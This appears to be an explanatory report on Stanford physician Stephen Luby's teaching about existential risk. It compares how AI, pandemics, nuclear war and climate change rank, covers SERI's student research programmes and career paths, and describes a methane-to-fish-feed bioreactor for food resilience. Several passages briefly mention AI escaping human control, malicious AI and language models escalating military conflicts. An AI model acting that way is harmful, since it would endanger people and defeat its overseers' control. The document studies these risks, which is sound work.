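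The trial is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because the models have improved a lot. Only about 5% of participants with AI and 7% of those without it finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who would be more dangerous users.

### Jobs, manipulation and trade

In *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, published by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), Luby, Edwards and two colleagues discussed SERI's third annual conference, held in April 2023. Asked about psychological effects and public health, Luby described a session led by David Luxton and Eleanore Watson. He said that people who cannot keep up with new technology may lose their work, and that influential AI systems may distort reality and manipulate behaviour, including through "prejudice and unfairness".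 These systems may also provide "supernormal stimuli", exaggerated versions of things people naturally respond to, which can become more engaging than real life. He said that all of these affect mental and public health.

None of them would end humanity, and the second is close to what Gebru wanted people to discuss. Luby was summarizing other people's session, so his answer is better evidence of what he thought was worth repeating than of his own priorities.

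In his next answer, Luby seems to give his own view. He said the health of more than eight billion people depends on trade in life-sustaining goods, which requires "trust, coordination and reciprocity". Several risks could undermine that trust, he said, and the resulting dysfunction could leave communities without enough energy, water and food. He did not name AI as one of those risks or say that manipulative AI destroys trust.

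The answer explains how a shock that kills few people directly could go on to kill a great many, which Stanford's account of the 2019 lecture did not. The result would more likely be collapse than extinction, since people who grow their own food and trade little would have a good chance of surviving.

### Where AI ranks

In these lectures, statements and interviews, Luby gives no probability for any of the four threats and never ranks them. The closest thing to a ranking is the timetable, which had as many lectures on AI as on nuclear war. This suggests that he and Edwards took AI about as seriously as nuclear war as a subject for teaching. However, they may just have been dividing the work evenly, since each covered two threats and spent two lectures on each.

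The 2023 statement places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. It omits climate change, but signing it did not mean dismissing that threat, since the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Luby considers an engineered disease a likelier cause of extinction than a natural one, but this does not show how he ranks AI. The Luby Lab website does not name AI in its list of existential risks. The list includes "catastrophic accidents/misuse" without specifying of what, so a word may be missing.

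Luby has therefore treated AI as comparable to the other three threats since at least 2020, and the reordered lessons suggest that he later came to see it as more urgent. The record does not support a more precise conclusion.

Others have compared the threats directly. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews research on what could kill everyone and how likely it is. It describes three ways AI could lead to catastrophe: more powerful warfare, faster progress in dangerous sciences such as biotechnology, and loss of control over a system with superhuman planning ability. The last has the most direct link to extinction. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with unaligned AI contributing the largest share. It also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which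 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

Little data supports these judgments, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have". Their review is more useful on the other threats, where they can trace the physical steps involved. In one model they cite, more than five billion people die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which would still leave billions alive.

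The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an international group of experts, published its findings in October 2026. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission compares threats by disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. It measures each threat as the difference in DALYs between plausible best and worst scenarios from 2025 to 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity is the largest threat by this measure, at 23.1 billion DALYs, or about 46 COVID-19 pandemics. The Commission still put malicious AI and nuclear war in a separate category above obesity, because they were the only two of its 17 threats with "extinction potential" before 2100.

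| Threat | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins on extinction | Lancet Commission, to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Loss of control has the most direct link; Ord's estimate is 1 in 10 | Extinction potential, for malicious AI |
| Engineered pandemic | Estimates range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 | Part of malicious AI, where AI helps make the weapon |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely as the main cause | Major catastrophic threat |
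| Nuclear war | Unlikely to cause it directly | Extinction potential, through famine |
| Climate change | Direct risk very low according to Ord; others say the worst cases are unexplored | Major catastrophic threat |

Both columns support Luby's judgment that engineered disease is the greater extinction risk, and both count against Edwards's ranking of climate change over AI, at least for this century. Edwards has a better case over a longer period. In the 2023 discussion he said climate change could threaten civilization within two to three centuries, whereas the course covered only the next 100 years. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, likewise takes the Commission's report to mean that climate change becomes a real extinction risk only after 2100.

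The Commission's odds for AI are old, and *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces them to a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Those figures also seem to cover every way AI might cause extinction, so they are a poor fit for the Commission's narrower category of malicious AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the next decade alone.

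AI's rank among these threats depends heavily on which probability is used. By a rough calculation, if AI killed all 8.2 billion people now alive, and each lost 40 years of life on average, the loss would be about 330 billion DALYs. At the superforecasters' 0.4%, the expected loss is 1.3 billion, barely above the one billion that the Commission required for a major threat. At the specialists' 3%, it is about 10 billion, still less than half the figure for obesity. AI overtakes obesity at about 7%, so it would rank first by Hubinger's estimate. These figures count only people alive today. If one also counts the future generations in Matheny's argument, which Luby assigned to his students in 2020, the expected loss could be many times that from obesity even at 0.4%.

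## What he tells students about careers and action

Luby does not appear to have given a talk or written an article about careers, so his advice has to be inferred from a few remarks to reporters, the last weeks of his course, and the programmes and research he has set up.

### His own route

The closest Luby comes to a career story is in Stanford News, where he said that worry about existential risk in medical school turned him towards infectious disease and global health. He had grown up near a likely target for Soviet missiles but did not go into arms control. When he graduated in 1986, there were hardly any jobs in existential risk as such, and the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees co-founded did not exist until 2012. Luby spent the next three decades mostly on diseases that do not threaten human extinction, such as diarrhoea and hepatitis C.

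Some of that work bears on the worst cases. Nipah virus has killed most of the people known to have caught it in Bangladesh, and it can spread from person to person. But handwashing and safe injections save lives whether or not a catastrophic pandemic ever comes. His career is therefore a good example, though perhaps an unplanned one, of what his course calls a "no-regrets" solution, meaning one worth having even if the danger never arrives.

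### "Many potential pathways"

Luby and Edwards taught the last lecture of the 2020 course, "Personal pathways", together on 10 June. The Stanford University syllabus has two lines on the lecture's content, "Many potential pathways" and "Matters for creative choice". It was the only lecture with no assigned reading.

The earlier lectures led up to this choice. On 1 June, Luby discussed the question "Can we influence the trajectory of the human future?" and what people have learned from tackling complex problems. Two days later, he and Edwards covered no-regrets solutions and "adapting to the inevitable", with a reading on how survivors might recover from a global catastrophe. Students first heard that they could lower the risks or prepare for the damage, and then that there were many ways to do either.

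The course also covered what individuals can do by changing their behaviour. Luby told Stanford News that students can struggle to understand "the full dimensions of our social selves" and the responsibility that might come with them. Edwards was more specific, writing in The Stanford Daily that changed behaviour during the pandemic was cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5% to 8%, and that real change would have to come from infrastructure. If he is right, a student's choice of work probably matters more than what they buy or how often they fly.

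### Ten weeks of research

SERI's first step towards the "skills and capacities" that Luby wanted students to build was a remote summer research programme, scheduled for 22 June to 28 August 2020. It offered each student a mentor as well as the $7,500 stipend. Students proposed their own projects, but two articles in The Stanford Daily differ on whether they also had to find their own mentors or SERI matched them.

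Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student who helped design the summer programme, described scores of detailed applications in 2020 on nuclear policy, bioengineering and climate change. Climate change, not AI, was the most popular topic.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) set limits on applicants' projects in an undated guide, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*. It asks for a proposal of under 500 words containing a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. SERI recommends concentrating on worst cases, so a project on the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) would qualify, but one on how climate change affects health in California would not. It also warns that ten weeks is too short to work out how humanity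 should govern all of AI.

Luby's own research group is less strict. Luby Lab's list of publications on existential risk includes work on how language models might escalate military conflicts, a study of psychological health among Bangladeshi adolescents exposed to floods, and a review of emergency care for people injured by explosive weapons. The last two probably wouldn't pass SERI's test. The guide is unsigned, so the strictness may come from the people who ran the programme more than from Luby.

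The programme is still running. According to Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship* (2025), that year's places were open only to Stanford students, who would get weekly advice from a mentor. The 2026 stipend was $8,000, according to CISAC (2026), the Stanford security centre that houses SERI. That is about 7% more than in 2020, well below inflation. Projects could be technical, political or philosophical. The listing showed 164 active applications after it closed. Outside money has again been important. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) records that the foundation gave $210,000 for stipends in May 2021. That was enough for 28 students at the 2020 rate.

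Vinjai Vale, the student who became interested in AI through the course, wanted to explore both its technical problems and its regulation. He wrote to The Stanford Daily that thinking only about the problems "can be a bit depressing", and that thinking about solutions gave him hope. SERI has noticed the same thing in other students. In a message to donors published by Founders Pledge, it described students so aware of the threats that they "risk being paralyzed by hopelessness", and said they respond with energy when teachers focus on solutions. SERI was likely to say this in a fundraising appeal, but Vale's remark supports it.

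### Methane into fish feed

Luby's most recent comments on action appeared in Physics Today in June 2026. He said that "engagement is very important" and that there are "huge technical agendas" for working out how humanity can lower the risks. The only example he gave was a bioreactor he is helping to design, which turns waste methane into protein for fish farms.

Luby came to this work indirectly. The engineer Craig Criddle's laboratory at Stanford was growing methane-eating bacteria to make a biodegradable plastic, according to *Transforming greenhouse gases into food*. Studies then suggested that the plastic could improve the health of aquatic animals that ate it, and Luby became involved because of this link to health and food.

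The bacteria, called methanotrophs, live wherever methane and oxygen occur together. They build their cells from some of the carbon in methane, and get energy by turning the rest into carbon dioxide. Engineers grow them in a chilled tank of water, into which they feed pressurized methane, oxygen, and nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus. They then separate out the cells and dry them into a powder that is about 70% protein. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, write the overall reaction as:

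CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

The first product is a simplified formula for dry cells. About 52% of the carbon ends up in the cells, and 16 grams of methane yield about 12.8 grams of cells, or 0.8 grams per gram of methane. *Metabolic engineering for single-cell protein production from renewable feedstocks and its applications* reports that the Danish company Unibio gets 0.7 grams of cells per gram of methane, which works out at half a gram of protein. *Biological conversion of methane to organic molecules* gives a higher figure for mixed cultures of bacteria, 0.64 grams of protein per gram of methane.

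The costs look promising on paper. Luby, Criddle and their colleagues modelled large American plants in 2021, and Stanford University's *The economics of making fish feed with 'stranded' methane* sets out the results:

| Source of methane | Cost per ton of feed |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas facilities | $1,531 |
| Landfills | $1,546 |
| Wastewater treatment plants | $1,645 |
| Natural gas bought from the grid | $1,783 |
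| Conventional fishmeal, ten-year average price | $1,600 |

Landfill methane is only about 3% cheaper than fishmeal. Electricity makes up more than 45% of the cost, so a modest rise in power prices would erase the advantage. Cheap power like that in Texas would lower the cost to $1,214.

Luby told Physics Today that, if the process becomes efficient and profitable, it would offer "resilience in the face of a food supply shortage". The tanks need no sunlight and very little land, which would matter most in a nuclear winter, when harvests could fail for five to ten years. García Martínez and colleagues calculate that round-the-clock construction could provide enough factories to meet 7% to 11% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, and 100% within 2.5 to 4.5 years. At the retail price they give, $3 to $5 per kilogram, an adult's daily 60 grams of protein would cost roughly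 26 to 43 cents.

The price is excellent, but food reserves would run down within months, so people would need other emergency foods to survive until the plants were ready. The calculation also assumes that most of the world's industry survives the disaster.

Another difficulty is that giving the powder to fish would be wasteful in a famine, because animals pass on just 3% to 31% of the calories in their feed. For that reason, García Martínez and colleagues considered only protein that people eat directly. People could eat the powder, but bacterial cells are rich in nucleic acids, which can cause gout and kidney stones, so factories making food for people would need an extra processing step.

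The best argument for making fish feed from methane protein is that someone will pay for it now. A profitable industry would have working plants and trained staff when a disaster struck, whereas nobody is likely to maintain idle emergency food factories for decades. But the world uses only five to six million tons of fishmeal a year. If methane protein replaced all of it, and people then ate that protein instead of feeding it to fish, it would supply the protein for about 2% of the world's population. The industry would therefore be useful mainly as a head start on building more plants.

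Luby's case is stronger for a single country. His team plans to work in Bangladesh, where imported raw materials account for more than half the cost of making fish feed, according to the Stanford Human and Planetary Health Initiative's *Transforming Methane into Fish Feed*. Local production would make the country less dependent on trade, which Luby worried in 2023 could break down. Bangladesh's waste gives off more than 2,000 tons of methane a day. At Unibio's yield, capturing all of it would provide about 1,000 tons of protein a day, enough for some 17 million people, or about a tenth of the population, if they ate it directly. No one could capture all the methane, so the real figure would be much lower.

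The team has built a laboratory-scale reactor and next wants a larger one to find out whether the process is technically and financially feasible. The Stanford Sustainability Accelerator describes the current aim as a small modular process. Labour costs more per unit of feed in a small plant, so the American estimates may be too favourable, although wages in Bangladesh are much lower.

This project, another no-regrets solution, is a better example for students than its small scale suggests. It needs microbiologists, engineers and economists, none of whom has to accept any particular estimate of the chance of extinction. Luby Lab's *Methane to Fish Feed* explains the work entirely in terms of climate, food and livelihoods.

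### What students can hear about now

SERI's annual symposium gives a fair idea of the choices it now puts in front of students. The 2025 meeting, on 4 April, was about how global challenges interact with the policies meant to deal with them. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025* (2025) lists experts on AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, much the same four subjects as the course. The theme on 3 April 2026 was "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk", and the programme in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) divides the day like this:

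| Subject | Minutes | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|
| AI: geopolitics and effects on society | 90 | Colin Kahl, Rob Reich |
| Biodefence: politics, economics and practical solutions | 75 | Ken Bernard, Alessandro Zulli |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 45 | Rose Gottemoeller |
| Public perception of strategic risks | 45 | Scott Sagan |
| Emerging technology and existential risks | 30 | Stuart Russell |
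| Technology, energy and the environment | 30 | Mark Jacobson |

AI got the most time at the symposium, and the total reaches two hours if Russell, a computer scientist, spoke only about his own field. The environment got half an hour, although climate change had attracted the most summer applicants in 2020. The symposium's theme explains part of the imbalance. Students also presented posters and ran club tables over lunch. An invitation to the event, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, advertised the chance to see student research "for the first time". Luby shared the closing session.

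### Many routes or one

Luby's "many potential pathways" differs from the approach of campus groups that steer students towards AI safety in particular, like those in the 2023 Washington Post report. Physics Today describes a newer group at the University of Chicago, where Jo Jiao, a student who helped start it, wants to interest others in AI safety and help them "orient their careers" towards it. The two approaches can evidently coexist in one institution, since the group belongs to the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, whose founder, Daniel Holz, says that students there do not like being told to pick one threat. SERI has likewise run a reading group on AI safety alongside others on biosecurity and the social sciences.

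The first reason for openness is fit. If the average person does three times as much good in AI safety as in biodefence, a student who would be five times as good at biodefence as at AI safety should still choose biodefence. Uncertainty is another reason, because AI's rank among the threats depends heavily on whose probability one uses, and a field that everyone left would be hard to rebuild. Holz adds that the danger from AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. People who understand those other areas will be needed too.

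The case for working on AI is that it is urgent and neglected. A first-year student who follows Luby into medicine will need more than a decade to qualify and specialize. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the next decade is roughly right, much of the danger will come before that student is ready. Climate change has had large research programmes for decades, so one more person there probably adds less. The argument from neglect was strong in 2020 but is weaker now that funders have spent heavily on training people for AI safety. Faster progress in AI has made the argument from urgency stronger.

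If a student could do either kind of work equally well, urgency should probably decide between them, but it is a poor reason to push a gifted biologist into machine learning. Luby's openness also has a weakness, because a student who hears that many pathways are good may take the one they would have taken anyway. SERI is more demanding in its guide for summer applicants, where it asks them to explain how their work would lower the risk and to write down their main doubts. A student could do the same for a career plan.
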